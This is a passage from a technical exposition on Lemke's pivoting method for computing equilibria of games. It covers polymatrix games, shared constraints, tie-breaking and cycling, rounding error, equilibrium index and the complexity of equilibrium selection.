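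Von Stengel and colleagues measured what the sequence form saves. They generated game trees with two choices at each node and random payoffs, in which the players alternate and each sees every earlier move except the opponent's last one. They solved each game twice, once in sequence form and once using a list of strategies with duplicates removed, with exact arithmetic on a 400 MHz Pentium.

| Tree nodes | Variables, strategies | Variables, sequences | Time, strategies | Time, sequences | Pivots, strategies | Pivots, sequences |
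|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 26 | 52 | 0.017 s | 0.14 s | 10 | 46 |
| 127 | 146 | 100 | 0.71 s | 0.89 s | 15 | 94 |
| 255 | 386 | 196 | 25 s | 6.0 s | 21 | 192 |
| 511 | 33,026 | 388 | too large | 50 s | – | 398 |
| 1,023 | 98,306 | 772 | too large | 464 s | – | 984 |

The strategy version needs few pivots because one pivot can change a whole plan, while a pivot in the sequence form changes one choice. But each pivot in the strategy version updates a far larger table. In the sequence form, doubling the size of the game tree multiplies the running time by about eight.

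### Polymatrix games

With three or more players, a player's expected payoff usually contains products of the other players' probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions are not linear. They are linear if players interact only in pairs, as in a polymatrix game. In such a game, each player plays a two-player game with every neighbour on a network, must use the same strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. *Semidefinite Network Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) traces polymatrix games back to Janovskaja.

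The all-or-nothing investment game with randomising players is of this type. Its LCP is the same as that of a capped game with caps of 1 and zeros on the diagonal of G. The proof that fixed caps exclude secondary rays does not depend on the diagonal, so Lemke's method with zeros on the cap rows also solves all of these games, barring ties.

In general, let C_ij be the matrix of player i's costs in its game with j, which is zero if they aren't neighbours. The rows of the LCP are Σ_j C_ij x_j − g_i**1** for the strategies of each player i, and the two inequalities that make up **1**'x_i = 1. Then z'Mz = Σ x_i'C_ij x_j, summed over all pairs i ≠ j, so M is copositive if we add a constant to the costs to make them nonnegative. Every solution w of LCP(0,M) again has x_i = 0 and g_i ≤ 0 for all i, so q'w = −Σ g_i is nonnegative. Lemke's method therefore computes one mixed strategy per player.

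*Copositive-Plus Lemke Algorithm Solves Polymatrix Games* (Miller and Zucker, 1991) uses the older guarantee, for copositive-plus matrices. The M above doesn't qualify, because z'Mz = 0 whenever only one player's x_i is nonzero. But we can add **1**'x_i to the cost of each of player i's strategies. At any valid profile this adds exactly 1 to the cost of every strategy, so the equilibria don't change. The sum z'Mz gains the term Σ (**1**'x_i)², so it is zero only if x = 0. The remaining entries of M cancel in M + M', which makes M copositive-plus. The inequalities always have a solution, because any strategies satisfy them if the g_i are low enough, so the older guarantee applies.

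Howson solved polymatrix games in 1972 with a recursive method, and Eaves used Lemke's method in 1973 on a class of games that also allows joint constraints. Miller and Zucker estimated from analysis, not timings, that their version improves on Howson's by a factor that grows with the size of the game and needs effort of the same order as Eaves's.

Miller and Zucker's intended applications were visual labelling and neural networks. *Efficient Simplex-like Methods for Equilibria of Nonsymmetric Analog Networks* (Miller and Zucker, 1992) shows that a network of amplifiers is a polymatrix game if each amplifier's output is a piecewise-linear function of its input. The simplest such amplifier passes its input on unchanged between a lower and an upper limit, as the best response does in a capped investment game. Pivoting doesn't need the symmetric connections that gradient descent, the usual way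 to find equilibria of these networks, relies on. But pivoting can't predict where a network goes from a given initial state, so it suits only models whose input enters the way the stand-alone investments b do, rather than as an initial state.

Much later, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2016) ran Lemke's method on 188,000 games in *An Empirical Study on Computing Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*. The runs took 26 months of processor time, or about six minutes per game. The games included auctions, contests in which two commanders divide soldiers among hills, and cooperation games on rings, stars and grids. Many have only two players, who hold private information. Such a game becomes a network game when each possible type of a player is treated as a separate player, linked to every type of the opponent.

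Deligkas and colleagues conclude that Lemke's method solves fairly large games exactly in reasonable time. They compared it with a descent method that repeatedly lowers the largest gain any player could make by deviating. The descent method took about half a minute per game and could handle games ten times as large, but it finds only approximate equilibria. In practice, these approximations were much better than its worst-case bound guarantees.

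Lemke's method is at a disadvantage on sparse networks in these tests because the reduction to an LCP adds a block of zero payoffs for every pair of players who aren't linked. For a ring of 50 players who each have the same number of strategies, the LCP stores 24.5 times as many payoffs as the game contains. The padding doesn't affect the guarantee, since zero blocks leave M copositive. A program that skipped these blocks would save work at first, but pivoting gradually fills the table with nonzero numbers.

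If the players' payoffs always add up to zero, a linear program finds an equilibrium, so Lemke's method isn't necessary. Ickstadt and colleagues extend this result to a simple model of quantum games, where strategies are positive semidefinite matrices with trace 1 instead of lists of probabilities. Outside the zero-sum case, the equilibria solve a semidefinite version of the LCP. Its feasible region is generally not a polyhedron, so pivoting from corner to corner no longer works.

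### Shared constraints

So far each player's constraints have involved only its own strategy. If players share a constraint, the plain method can fail. Suppose two players who don't influence each other's payoffs have stand-alone investments of 1 and 8 and share a budget of 5. Every split in which player 1 gets between 0 and 1 and player 2 gets the rest is an equilibrium. If each player has its own multiplier for the budget, the rows are

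v1 = −1 + x1 + λ1 + z0

v2 = −8 + x2 + λ2 + z0

s1 = 5 − x1 − x2 + z0

s2 = 5 − x1 − x2 + z0

The method starts at z0 = 8 and raises x2 to 6.5, where z0 = 1.5 and the slacks s1 and s2 reach zero together because their rows are identical. If s2 leaves, λ2 enters, and two pivots later the method reaches the equilibrium (1, 4). If s1 leaves, λ1 enters, but λ1 appears only in the row of v1, which is already positive and increases with λ1, so the method stops on a secondary ray.

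In a capped game this can't happen, because a player whose slack is zero must be investing up to its cap. Here player 2 has used up the budget while player 1 invests nothing. The theorem gives no guarantee here either, because z'Mz = x1² + x2² − λ1x2 − λ2x1 is negative when x2 = 1 and λ1 = 2 are the only nonzero entries. In the interdiction game, the same cross products have a plus sign because one defender's spending loosens the other's constraints, whereas here it tightens them.

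One way to avoid this is to use the common multiplier from the earlier shared-budget example, which leads to a variational equilibrium. The budget then needs only one row, and the cross products disappear. In the example, Lemke's method finds λ = 3 and the split (0, 5), because player 1 wants none of the budget at that multiplier. Schiro and colleagues instead modify Lemke's method so that it can also find equilibria in which the multipliers differ between players.

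### Linear-quadratic games in control

Engineers use games with shared constraints to control systems with several decision makers, such as vehicles in the same airspace or on the same road. In game-theoretic model predictive control, each controller plans some steps ahead while accounting for the others' plans, carries out the first step, and then plans again. The controllers therefore have to solve a new game at every time step, often within milliseconds.

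Bemporad considers games in which the costs are quadratic and the constraints linear, and looks for the variational equilibrium. Write the constraints as Kx ≤ k and the marginal costs as Gx + c, where x'Gx > 0 for every nonzero x. Setting x = −G⁻¹(c + K'λ) gives the smaller LCP that was faster in the tests described earlier, with

M = KG⁻¹K', q = k + KG⁻¹c.

G⁻¹ is positive definite because G is, so λ'Mλ ≥ 0 for every λ, with equality only if K'λ = 0. Hence M is copositive, and any λ in SOL(0,M) satisfies K'λ = 0. For such a λ, q'λ = k'λ ≥ (Kx̄)'λ = 0, where x̄ is any feasible point. The theorem therefore applies whenever the constraints have a solution.

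Bemporad compares this dual form and the primal form, which keeps the decisions as variables, with an active-set method called GoldNash. GoldNash starts from the equilibrium without inequality constraints and treats the most violated constraint as binding. It adjusts the solution, releases any constraint whose multiplier would turn negative, and repeats. DAQP, another active-set code, combines this idea with a splitting method. The table shows average times in milliseconds on 100 random games, each with five decisions and ten shared inequalities per player.

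| Players | Equality constraints | Lemke, primal | Lemke, dual | GoldNash | DAQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10 | – | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 25 | – | 35.7 | 9.4 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 0 | too slow | 21.6 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 50 | – | 227.8 | 37.9 | 134.6 |

The primal form can't handle equality constraints directly. On the games with 20 players and no equality constraints, a general-purpose interior-point method took 128 milliseconds and ADMM, a general-purpose splitting method, took 305. The dual form is probably fast partly because it starts with all multipliers at zero, which puts the decisions at the unconstrained equilibrium. Only constraints that matter then require pivots. The primal form starts with every decision at its lower bound.

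In a simulated control problem with three players, Bemporad increased the planning horizon to 30 steps, which gives 183 decision variables. GoldNash slowed down less than either form of Lemke's method as the horizon grew, and DAQP did extremely well throughout. Lemke's method is slower than GoldNash on these games, but it is guaranteed to converge. GoldNash solved every random game in the tests but has no proof of convergence, and Bemporad notes that it may cycle and need another strategy.

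### What bounded strategy sets supply

The second condition held for much the same reason in most of these games, and one short argument covers them. Let the players choose x ≥ 0 subject to Kx ≤ k, with marginal costs Gx + c and one multiplier for each constraint. An equality counts as two inequalities. Then

M = [[G, K'], [−K, 0]], q = (c, k),

and, as in a capped game, M is copositive exactly when G is. Suppose w = (x,λ) solves LCP(0,M), and let x̄ be a feasible profile. Since x ≥ 0 and Kx ≤ 0, the profile x̄ + tx is feasible for every t ≥ 0. If the strategy sets are bounded, x must be zero. The rows of x then reduce to K'λ ≥ 0, and

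q'w = k'λ ≥ (Kx̄)'λ = x̄'K'λ ≥ 0.

If the strategy sets are bounded and nonempty, q lies in the dual cone for every c. Caps, budgets and requirements that probabilities sum to 1 all bound the strategy sets.

When the sets are unbounded, another condition has to rule out a nonzero x. In the control games, the positivity of x'Gx does this. The same happens in a traffic game that Meunier and Pradeau (2014) write as an LCP in *Computing Solutions of the Multiclass Network Equilibrium Problem with Affine Cost Functions*. Several classes of traffic, such as cars and trucks, share a road network, and each driver takes the lowest-cost route from the origin to the destination of their class. The cost of road a to a driver of class k is α_ak times the total traffic on the road plus a constant, where α_ak > 0.

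The constraints say only that traffic of each class leaves its origin, arrives at its destination and doesn't vanish on the way. They don't stop traffic from circling a loop, so the set of flows is unbounded if the network has loops. But if x_ak is the traffic of class k on road a, then

x'Gx = Σ_a (Σ_k α_ak x_ak)(Σ_k x_ak),

which is positive unless every road is empty. Hence x = 0 in SOL(0,M). As in the interdiction game, the multipliers are then potentials that can't rise along any road, and q'w adds up, for each class, the amount of traffic times the drop from origin to destination. This is nonnegative because a route exists, so the theorem applies.

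With a single class, the equilibrium is the solution of a convex optimisation problem. With several classes, G need not be positive semidefinite. For example, if two classes have α = 1 and α = 8 on the same road, x'Gx = (x_1 + 8x_2)(x_1 + x_2), which is negative at x = (−2, 1). But traffic is never negative, so G only needs to be copositive. Meunier and Pradeau developed a variant of Lemke's method for this game that pivots on the road network itself, much as the network simplex method does for minimum-cost flows.

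## Ties and degenerate instances

The guarantees so far assumed nondegeneracy, which rules out ties. But ties are common in network games, because modellers often give every player the same data, and identical players reach the same threshold at the same moment. How a program breaks a tie can determine which equilibrium Lemke's method returns, and a poor choice can make the method cycle. The lexicographic rule prevents cycling, so the convergence theorem holds without assuming nondegeneracy.

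### What counts as degenerate

LCP(q,M) is degenerate if it has a solution at which z_i and y_i are both zero for some index i. In a capped game, x_i and v_i are both zero when player i's target equals 0, and λ_i and s_i are both zero when the target equals the cap. So a capped game is degenerate if some player's target equals 0 or the cap at some equilibrium.

In the augmented system y = q + Mz + d z0, a complementary vertex with z0 > 0 normally has one index i for which y_i and z_i are both zero. Garg, Hoefer and Mehlhorn (2017) call this index a double label in *Approximating the Nash Social Welfare with Budget-Additive Valuations*. The augmented system is nondegenerate if every such vertex has exactly one double label and every solution has none. If a vertex has two, more than two edges can meet there, and the proof that the path never returns to a vertex no longer holds.

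The LCP can be degenerate without causing a tie on the path. The two-layer game from *United We Fall*, with b = (1, 0.5), G_12 = 2 and G_21 = 0.6, is degenerate because player 1's target is zero at the equilibrium (0, 0.5). But with d = (1,1), Lemke's method lowers the tax from 1 to 0 while player 1's investment rises from 0 to 1, and it reaches the other equilibrium, (1, 0), without a tie.

### A continuum of equilibria

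A nondegenerate LCP has finitely many solutions. To prove this, call the list of variables that are zero at a solution its pattern. At a nondegenerate solution exactly one member of each pair is zero, so an LCP with m rows has at most 2^m patterns. Suppose two different solutions share a pattern. On the straight line through them, the equations hold and the variables in the pattern stay at zero. Some other variable changes along the line, so it falls in one of the two directions. Follow the line that way until a positive variable first reaches zero. This point is still a solution, but it has one zero too many, which contradicts nondegeneracy. Each pattern therefore belongs to at most one solution. ∎

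So a game with a continuum of equilibria is degenerate. For example, the matching players with caps of 3 and b = (1, −1) have the equilibria (1 + t, t) for t from 0 to 2. Player 2's target is exactly 0 at one end, (1, 0), and player 1's target is exactly its cap at the other, (3, 2). The converse is false, since the two-layer game is degenerate but has only two equilibria.

### Identical players

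Give both players of Game A the same numbers, b = (4,4) and u = (3,3). The equilibria are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (4/3, 4/3), and none of them has a player on a threshold, so the LCP is nondegenerate. With d = (1,1,1,1), however, the augmented system is degenerate, because v1 and v2 both reach zero when the tax has fallen to 4. If v1 leaves, the rows become

z0 = 4 − x1 − 2x2 − λ1 + v1

v2 = 0 + x1 − x2 − λ1 + λ2 + v1

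s1 = 7 − 2x1 − 2x2 − λ1 + v1

s2 = 7 − x1 − 3x2 − λ1 + v1

Now x1 enters and rises to 3.5, where s1 leaves. Then λ1 enters, z0 leaves, and the method returns (3, 0). If v2 leaves at the start instead, the same steps with the players swapped lead to (0, 3).

A third edge leads down from the tied vertex to the symmetric equilibrium (4/3, 4/3), and both players invest (4 − z0)/3 along it. The method never takes this edge, because as soon as x1 rises, v2 rises by the same amount and player 2 no longer wants to invest.

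With influences of 0.5 instead of 2, both ways of breaking the tie lead to the only equilibrium, (8/3, 8/3). If x1 enters after the tie, the row of v2 contains −0.5x1, so v2 blocks x1 immediately and leaves in a pivot of length zero. Then x2 enters, and x1 rises with it until the method reaches the equilibrium. The other case is symmetric.

### Ties in the interdiction game

In the interdiction game, the vector q contains one −1 for each defender, in the row of its adversary's destination. When d is a vector of ones, these rows reach zero together at z0 = 1, so the first ratio test is tied whenever there are two or more defenders. Further ties are likely because many constants are equal. For example, in the grid example with two defenders, 36 of the 42 entries of q are zero.

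That example also has a continuum of equilibria, so its LCP is degenerate. Sreekumaran and colleagues ran best responses from nine starting points and found nine different equilibria.

The LCP of every interdiction game is degenerate, even if the equilibrium investments are unique. Only differences between a defender's potentials matter, and the π rows are all zero at a solution, so adding the same amount to all of a defender's potentials gives another solution. Lemke's method stops at a vertex. At least one of each defender's potentials must be zero there, and so is its row. The theorem that Sreekumaran and colleagues quote applies only to nondegenerate problems, so as quoted it does not apply to any interdiction game.

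The LCPs for two-player and polymatrix games have the same defect. They split the equation **1**'x = 1 into two inequalities. Both have zero slack at every solution, and raising g⁺ and g⁻ by the same amount changes nothing else. This happens even when the game is nondegenerate by the usual definition. Von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, calls a two-player game nondegenerate if no mixed strategy that uses k pure strategies has more than k pure best responses. Games with several moves often violate this condition, because if a player's strategy never leads to some information set of the opponent, all the opponent's choices there are equally good replies.

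### A run that never ends

Suppose that three players sit in a ring, each with a stand-alone investment of 1 and no cap. Player 2's investment discourages player 1 with weight 2, player 3's discourages player 2, and player 1's discourages player 3:

v1 = −1 + x1 + 2x2 + z0

v2 = −1 + x2 + 2x3 + z0

v3 = −1 + 2x1 + x3 + z0

G is a P-matrix, and the only equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In *Some remarks on an interval arithmetic version of the Lemke algorithm*, Schäfer takes this LCP from Kostreva's 1979 paper on cycling.

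All three rows are tied at z0 = 1. Suppose that the program always breaks ties in favour of the row nearest the top of its table. Then v1 leaves, x1 enters, v2 leaves in a pivot of length zero, and the program begins the following loop:

| Basic variables | Enters | Blocks at once | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| z0, x1, v3 | x2 | x1 and v3 | x1 |
| z0, x2, v3 | v1 | v3 | v3 |
| z0, x2, v1 | x3 | x2 and v1 | x2 |
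| z0, x3, v1 | v2 | v1 | v1 |
| z0, x3, v2 | x1 | x3 and v2 | x3 |
| z0, x1, v2 | v3 | v2 | v2 |

After the last row, the basis is the same as in the first row, and x2 enters again. Throughout the loop the tax is 1 and nobody invests, so the point stays the same while the list of basic variables changes. At each of the three ties, letting the v variable leave would have led to the equilibrium one pivot later.

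Chang (1979) shows in *Least-Index Resolution of Degeneracy in Linear Complementarity Problems* that this example is as small as possible. If no entry of d is negative, Lemke's method can cycle only when M has at least three rows, so it cannot cycle on two-player games without caps. If M is a P-matrix or positive semidefinite, any cycle has at least six steps.

### The lexicographic rule

Ties depend on exact coincidences, so a tiny change in q removes them. Replace q by

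q(ε) = q + (ε, ε², …, ε^m)

for a small positive ε. At any basis, the value of each basic variable is then a polynomial in ε. Its coefficients on ε, …, ε^m are not all zero, because these lists of coefficients start out linearly independent, one power in each row, and pivots only rescale and combine rows. A nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots, and there are finitely many bases. So for every small enough ε, no basic variable is zero at any basis, and the augmented system is nondegenerate.

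The program doesn't need a numerical value for ε. When two rows tie in the ratio test, it compares their coefficients on ε, each divided by the absolute value of the row's coefficient on the entering variable. If these ratios tie too, it does the same with the coefficients on ε², and so on. At the first difference, the basic variable in the row with the smaller ratio leaves the basis. This is called the lexicographic rule because it compares lists of numbers the way a dictionary orders words. Two rows can't tie at every power of ε, because their lists of coefficients would then be proportional.

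The lists need no extra storage, because adding ε^i to row i has the same effect as replacing y_i by y_i − ε^i. After any number of pivots, the coefficient of ε^i in a row is minus that row's coefficient on y_i, except in y_i's own row while y_i is basic, where it is 1.

In the ring, the perturbation makes the stand-alone investments 1 − ε, 1 − ε² and 1 − ε³. Player 3's is now the largest, so v3 leaves first. Then x3 enters, v1 leaves and x1 enters, and the rows that were tied are

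x3 = ε − ε³ − x1 + …

v2 = ε + ε² − 2ε³ − 3x1 + …

The first would reach zero when x1 is about ε, and the second when x1 is about ε/3, so v2 leaves and x2 enters. All three investments then rise together until z0 leaves at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), after four pivots in all.

For linear programs, *The use of Grossone in Mathematical Programming and Operations Research* (2011) describes the same link between a small perturbation and the lexicographic rule. It notes that the rule leaves the choice of entering variable completely free, unlike Bland's rule, an alternative for the simplex method. This matters even more in Lemke's method, which determines the entering variable, so a tie-breaking rule can choose only the leaving one.

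### The theorem without nondegeneracy

The perturbed problem has to satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem too. M is unchanged, so it is still copositive and SOL(0,M) is the same set. This set contains only non-negative vectors w, so

q(ε)'w = q'w + ε w_1 + ε² w_2 + … + ε^m w_m ≥ q'w ≥ 0.

So q(ε) lies in the dual cone whenever q does. For every small enough ε, Lemke's method solves the perturbed problem, and the lexicographic rule makes the same pivots. The final values are non-negative for all small positive ε, so they are non-negative at ε = 0, where they solve the original problem. This proves the following theorem:

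If M is copositive and q lies in the dual cone of SOL(0,M), Lemke's method with a positive covering vector and the lexicographic rule finds a solution of LCP(q,M).

The convergence guarantee also covers degenerate instances of the interdiction game and of two-player and polymatrix games. The result for capped games with an arbitrary G, which uses zeros on the cap rows of d, extends in the same way. Its proof needs only positive caps, and the perturbation lowers each b_i slightly and raises each cap slightly, so the caps stay positive.

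The perturbation must have the right sign. For the matching players without caps, the theorem requires b_1 + b_2 ≤ 0. With b = (1, −1), the sum is zero, so q lies on the boundary of the dual cone. Raising q slightly leaves one equilibrium, close to (1, 0). Lowering q makes b_1 + b_2 positive, so no equilibrium exists.

In the same game, z0 and v2 reach zero together as x1 rises to 1, so either can leave the basis. If z0 leaves, the method stops at the solution (1, 0). If v2 leaves, x2 enters and can increase without limit, so the method reports a secondary ray even though z0 is already zero and the current point is a solution. A program should therefore always choose z0 to leave when it is among the tied variables.

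The lexicographic rule prevents cycling, but secondary rays can still occur when the theorem's other conditions fail. In the shared-budget game with stand-alone investments of 1 and 8, the slacks s1 and s2 are always equal. The rule perturbs the later row by a smaller amount, so the slack in that row leaves. As a result, the method finds (1, 4) if s2 is listed last but ends on a ray if s1 is.

### Simpler ways to break ties

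Chang proposed a rule that is easier to program, in which the tied variable with the smallest index leaves and z0 counts as index 0. With this rule, Lemke's method always stops when M is a P-matrix or positive semidefinite. In the ring, for example, x1 leaves at the first tie in the loop, but v1 leaves instead of x2 at the next tie, and the method exits the loop.

The least-index rule isn't safe for all copositive matrices. Chang's counterexample has

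M = [[2, 3, 3, 2], [2, 2, 2, 3], [2, 3, 3, 1], [1, 1, 1, 2]], q = (−10, −10, −10, −8),

with d all ones. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry turns this into a free-riding game with four players and b = (5, 5, 10/3, 4), which is the kind of game the convergence theorem covers most easily. After three pivots, the method enters a loop of four steps with z0 = 6. Choosing differently at a single tie leads to the equilibrium (0, 0, 2.4, 2.8).

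If the third entry of q is −9.5 instead of −10, the loop has the same four steps, but the point now moves. The tax goes from 5 to 5.5, stays there for a step, rises to 6 and falls back to 5. A program that only checks whether the point has stopped moving would miss this cycle.

We can also draw the covering vector d at random. Suppose that a complementary vertex with z0 > 0 has two double labels. Then at most m − 2 entries of z and y are positive, so y − Mz = q + z0 d is a combination of at most m − 2 columns of the matrix [I, −M]. Since z0 > 0, d lies in the span of q and these columns, which has dimension at most m − 1. There are finitely many such spaces, so with probability one, a random d lies in none of them.

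With a random positive d, ties can therefore occur only in the last ratio test, when z0 reaches zero, and they are resolved by letting z0 leave. The theorem holds for every positive d, so its guarantee still applies. When players are identical, the random choice of d determines which of them invest.

### Rounding error

These arguments assume exact arithmetic. On an ordinary computer, rounding can create or remove a tie. For example, consider a scaled-down copy of the symmetric version of Game A, in which both stand-alone investments are 0.3 and both caps are 0.225. If a program computes player 2's stand-alone investment as 0.1 + 0.2, standard floating-point arithmetic gives a number slightly above 0.3. This removes the tie, and the program returns the equilibrium in which only player 2 invests.

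Large solvers look for near ties rather than exact ones. PATH, the solver Sreekumaran and colleagues used, has a rule called DEVEX that allows variables to fall slightly below zero and then chooses the row with the largest coefficient among those that nearly tie. Dividing by a larger coefficient magnifies rounding errors less. PATH combines this with EXPAND, a procedure from *A practical anti-cycling procedure for linearly constrained optimization* (1989). EXPAND slightly increases the tolerance over a long sequence of steps so that every step can have positive length.

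In linear programming, steps of positive length improve the objective, which makes it hard to return to an earlier point. Even so, Hall and McKinnon (2004) show in *The simplest examples where the simplex method cycles* that EXPAND is not guaranteed to prevent cycling. Lemke's method has no objective, and it avoids returning to an earlier point only because it stays on a single path. A small step off that path can put it on a closed loop elsewhere in the polyhedron.

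In *Formulation, degeneracy, and finite precision*, Munson found such loops in practice. The test problems were random LCPs with strictly positive matrices, for which Lemke's method with a proper tie-breaking rule is guaranteed to find a solution. PATH's implementation cycled, and Munson traced the cycles to DEVEX and EXPAND, which shift the path slightly. Munson conjectures that even the lexicographic rule can cycle in finite precision, because rounding also shifts the path. Using a random covering vector with the textbook ratio test solved these problems efficiently.

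Exact fractions avoid the difficulty, but they become long and slow as the problem grows. Schäfer instead tests interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. A successful run proves that a solution lies within the final intervals. It isn't clear how to extend the lexicographic rule to intervals, so Schäfer's program leaves it out and cycles on the ring. When Schäfer widened one of the three −1s to an interval one billionth long, the program stopped after four pivots with intervals around 1/3.

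The intervals also widen with every operation. For example, subtracting [1, 2] from itself gives [−1, 1] instead of 0. In one family of P-matrix problems, where only the entries of q needed rounding, the program first failed at 107 variables, although every problem in the family has exactly one solution.

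## Which equilibrium is found, and how many pivots it takes

When a game has several equilibria, Lemke's method returns only one of them, and the covering vector d determines which. In a nondegenerate capped game, just under half of the equilibria cannot be reached with any d. The method can also need exponentially many pivots, even on games that are easy to solve in other ways.

### Choosing an equilibrium through d

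On Game A with d = (1,1,1,1), player 1 started to invest first and the method ended at (3, 0). With d = (4,1,1,1), the first row becomes

v1 = −4 + x1 + 2x2 + λ1 + 4z0

and the others stay the same. Player 1 now pays a tax of 4z0 on each unit it invests, while player 2 pays z0. Coming down the primary ray, v2 reaches zero at z0 = 3, long before v1 would at z0 = 1, so player 2 starts first:

| x1 | x2 | λ2 | z0 | Variable that enters next |
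|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | x2 |
| 0 | 2.75 | 0 | 0.25 | λ2 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |

The method ends at (0, 2.5). With d = (d1, 1, 1, 1), player 1 starts first if 4/d1 > 3. Whichever player starts first keeps the other at zero until the method ends, so the method returns (3, 0) when d1 is below 4/3 and (0, 2.5) when d1 is above 4/3.

With the quadratic payoffs, the players earn 7.5 in total at (3, 0) and 4.375 at (0, 2.5). A modeller who reports a single equilibrium should therefore report d as well, or run the method with several choices of d.

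The Lemke–Howson method offers a similar choice. *Nash equilibria in semidefinite games and Lemke-Howson paths* (Ickstadt, Theobald and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as giving one pure strategy a bonus so large that its owner always plays it, then following an equilibrium as the bonus changes, until the bonus reaches zero. Each pure strategy gives one path, so the method can find at most as many equilibria as the two players have pure strategies in total. Lemke's method allows infinitely many vectors d, but that doesn't make every equilibrium reachable.

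### The index of an equilibrium

Let α be the set of indices i with z_i > 0 at a solution z of LCP(q,M). The index of the solution is the sign of det M_αα, the principal minor formed from the rows and columns in α. If α is empty, the determinant is defined as 1. If the LCP is nondegenerate, this minor is nonzero at every solution, since otherwise z would lie on a line segment of solutions.

In a capped game, a player at its cap contributes both x_i and λ_i to α, and together these two multiply the determinant by 1. Only the players strictly between zero and their caps matter, so the index is the sign of the minor of G that belongs to them. In Game A:

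| Equilibrium | Positive variables | Minor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | x1, λ1 | 1 | +1 |
| (0, 2.5) | x2, λ2 | 1 | +1 |
| (2/3, 5/3) | x1, x2 | 1 − 4 = −3 | −1 |

A path that starts on the primary ray can end only at a solution with index +1. To prove this, let α now be the set of positive z variables on an edge of the path. We claim that the tax z0 falls along edges where det M_αα is positive and rises where it is negative.

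Take a vertex where z0 = z̄0 > 0 and where z_k and y_k are both zero. On one of its two edges y_k is positive and the set is α. On the other z_k is positive and the set is α together with k. Solving the equations of α for z_α gives, on the first edge,

y_k = r(z0 − z̄0) > 0

for some number r. On the second edge y_k stays at zero, which gives

r(z0 − z̄0) = −s z_k, where s is the second edge's determinant divided by the first edge's.

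If s is positive, z0 − z̄0 has opposite signs on the two edges, so the tax keeps moving in the same direction as the path passes the vertex. If s is negative, the signs agree and the tax turns round. The tax therefore changes direction exactly when the determinant changes sign. On the primary ray the determinant is 1 and the tax falls. On the last edge the tax falls to zero, so the determinant must be positive there too. ∎

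(If the tax stays constant along an edge, the determinant is zero, but a small change in M removes such edges without altering the sequence of pivots.)

The rule explains the successful run on Game B, where the tax rose only while both players were between their bounds. On that edge the determinant is det G = −3.

The argument doesn't depend on d, so no covering vector leads from the primary ray to (2/3, 5/3). The method can reach it only from another equilibrium, as it did earlier from (0, 2.5). On a path between two equilibria, the tax rises from zero at one end and falls back to zero at the other, so the two equilibria have opposite indices. If the primary ray is the only ray, the indices of all solutions add up to +1. This holds in every nondegenerate capped game when d has zeros on the cap rows. Such a game with 2k + 1 equilibria has k of index −1.

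An index of +1 doesn't ensure that some d leads to the equilibrium. Suppose that three players without caps each have a stand-alone investment of 1 and that all influences between them are 2. The game has seven equilibria:

| Who invests | Number of equilibria | Investment of each investor | Minor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player | 3 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Two players | 3 | 1/3 | −3 | −1 |
| All three | 1 | 1/5 | 5 | +1 |

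For any positive d, the player i with the smallest weight d_i starts investing first, at z0 = 1/d_i. While only this player invests, the row of any other player j is v_j = 1 + (d_j − 2d_i)z0. This is nonnegative at z0 = 1/d_i and equals 1 at z0 = 0, so player j never starts investing. The method therefore always ends with a single investor and never finds the equilibrium in which all three invest.

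The equilibria that the method misses also tend to be unstable. In Game A, if player 1 raises its investment slightly above 2/3, player 2 cuts its own by twice as much, and player 1 then wants to be four times as far from 2/3 as before. More generally, if players adjust gradually towards their best responses, an equilibrium of a nondegenerate game can attract them only if all eigenvalues of the relevant submatrix of G have positive real parts. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it is then positive and the index is +1. An equilibrium with index +1 can still be unstable, as when all three players invest in the example above and the eigenvalues are 5, −1 and −1.

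The corresponding theory for two-player games goes back to Shapley in 1974. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* cites a result that characterizes the index without reference to any algorithm. An isolated equilibrium has index +1 exactly when one can make it the game's only equilibrium by adding strategies that are inferior replies at that equilibrium.

### Three search problems of increasing difficulty

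The complementary vertices form a directed graph in which each vertex has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge. The graph is far too large to list, but one pivot computes a vertex's neighbours, and the sign of a determinant determines which of them comes next. The start of the path from the primary ray is a source (a vertex with no predecessor), as are solutions with index −1. Solutions with index +1 are sinks (vertices with no successor).

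How hard it is to find an equilibrium depends on which end of which path one accepts:

| Accepted answer in a two-player game | Task in the graph | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium | Find any other source or sink | PPAD |
| Any equilibrium of index +1 | Find any sink | PPADS |
| An equilibrium that Lemke–Howson would return | Find the end of the path from a given source | PSPACE |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Papadimitriou introduced PPAD in 1994 for problems in which a solution must exist because a path with one end must have another. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

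The result for index +1 dates from 2026. Its proof starts from an arbitrary graph of this kind and builds a map from the unit square to itself, with one fixed point of index +1 for each sink and one of index −1 for each source other than the given one. The proof then turns the map into an LCP and the LCP into a two-player game, keeping the sign of the same determinant at each step. Every PPAD problem also lies in PPADS, but nobody has shown the reverse, so requiring index +1 may make the search harder.

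Finding the equilibrium at the end of one particular path is, as far as anyone knows, much harder still than finding any equilibrium. The problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, because a program that follows the path needs to store only the current basis. In *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2018) prove that the problem has no fast algorithm unless every problem in PSPACE has one. It is easy to check that a proposed answer is an equilibrium, but there is no known quick way to check that it lies at the end of the right path.

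The Lemke–Howson method can start from any pure strategy, so the hardness proof must cover every start. Goldberg and colleagues embed two copies of a hard game in a larger one. Whichever strategy starts the path, at least one copy doesn't contain it, and the equilibrium found encodes the answer in that copy. They prove the same hardness for Harsanyi and Selten's procedure for selecting a single equilibrium, and for van den Elzen and Talman's algorithm, which starts from a chosen pair of strategies.

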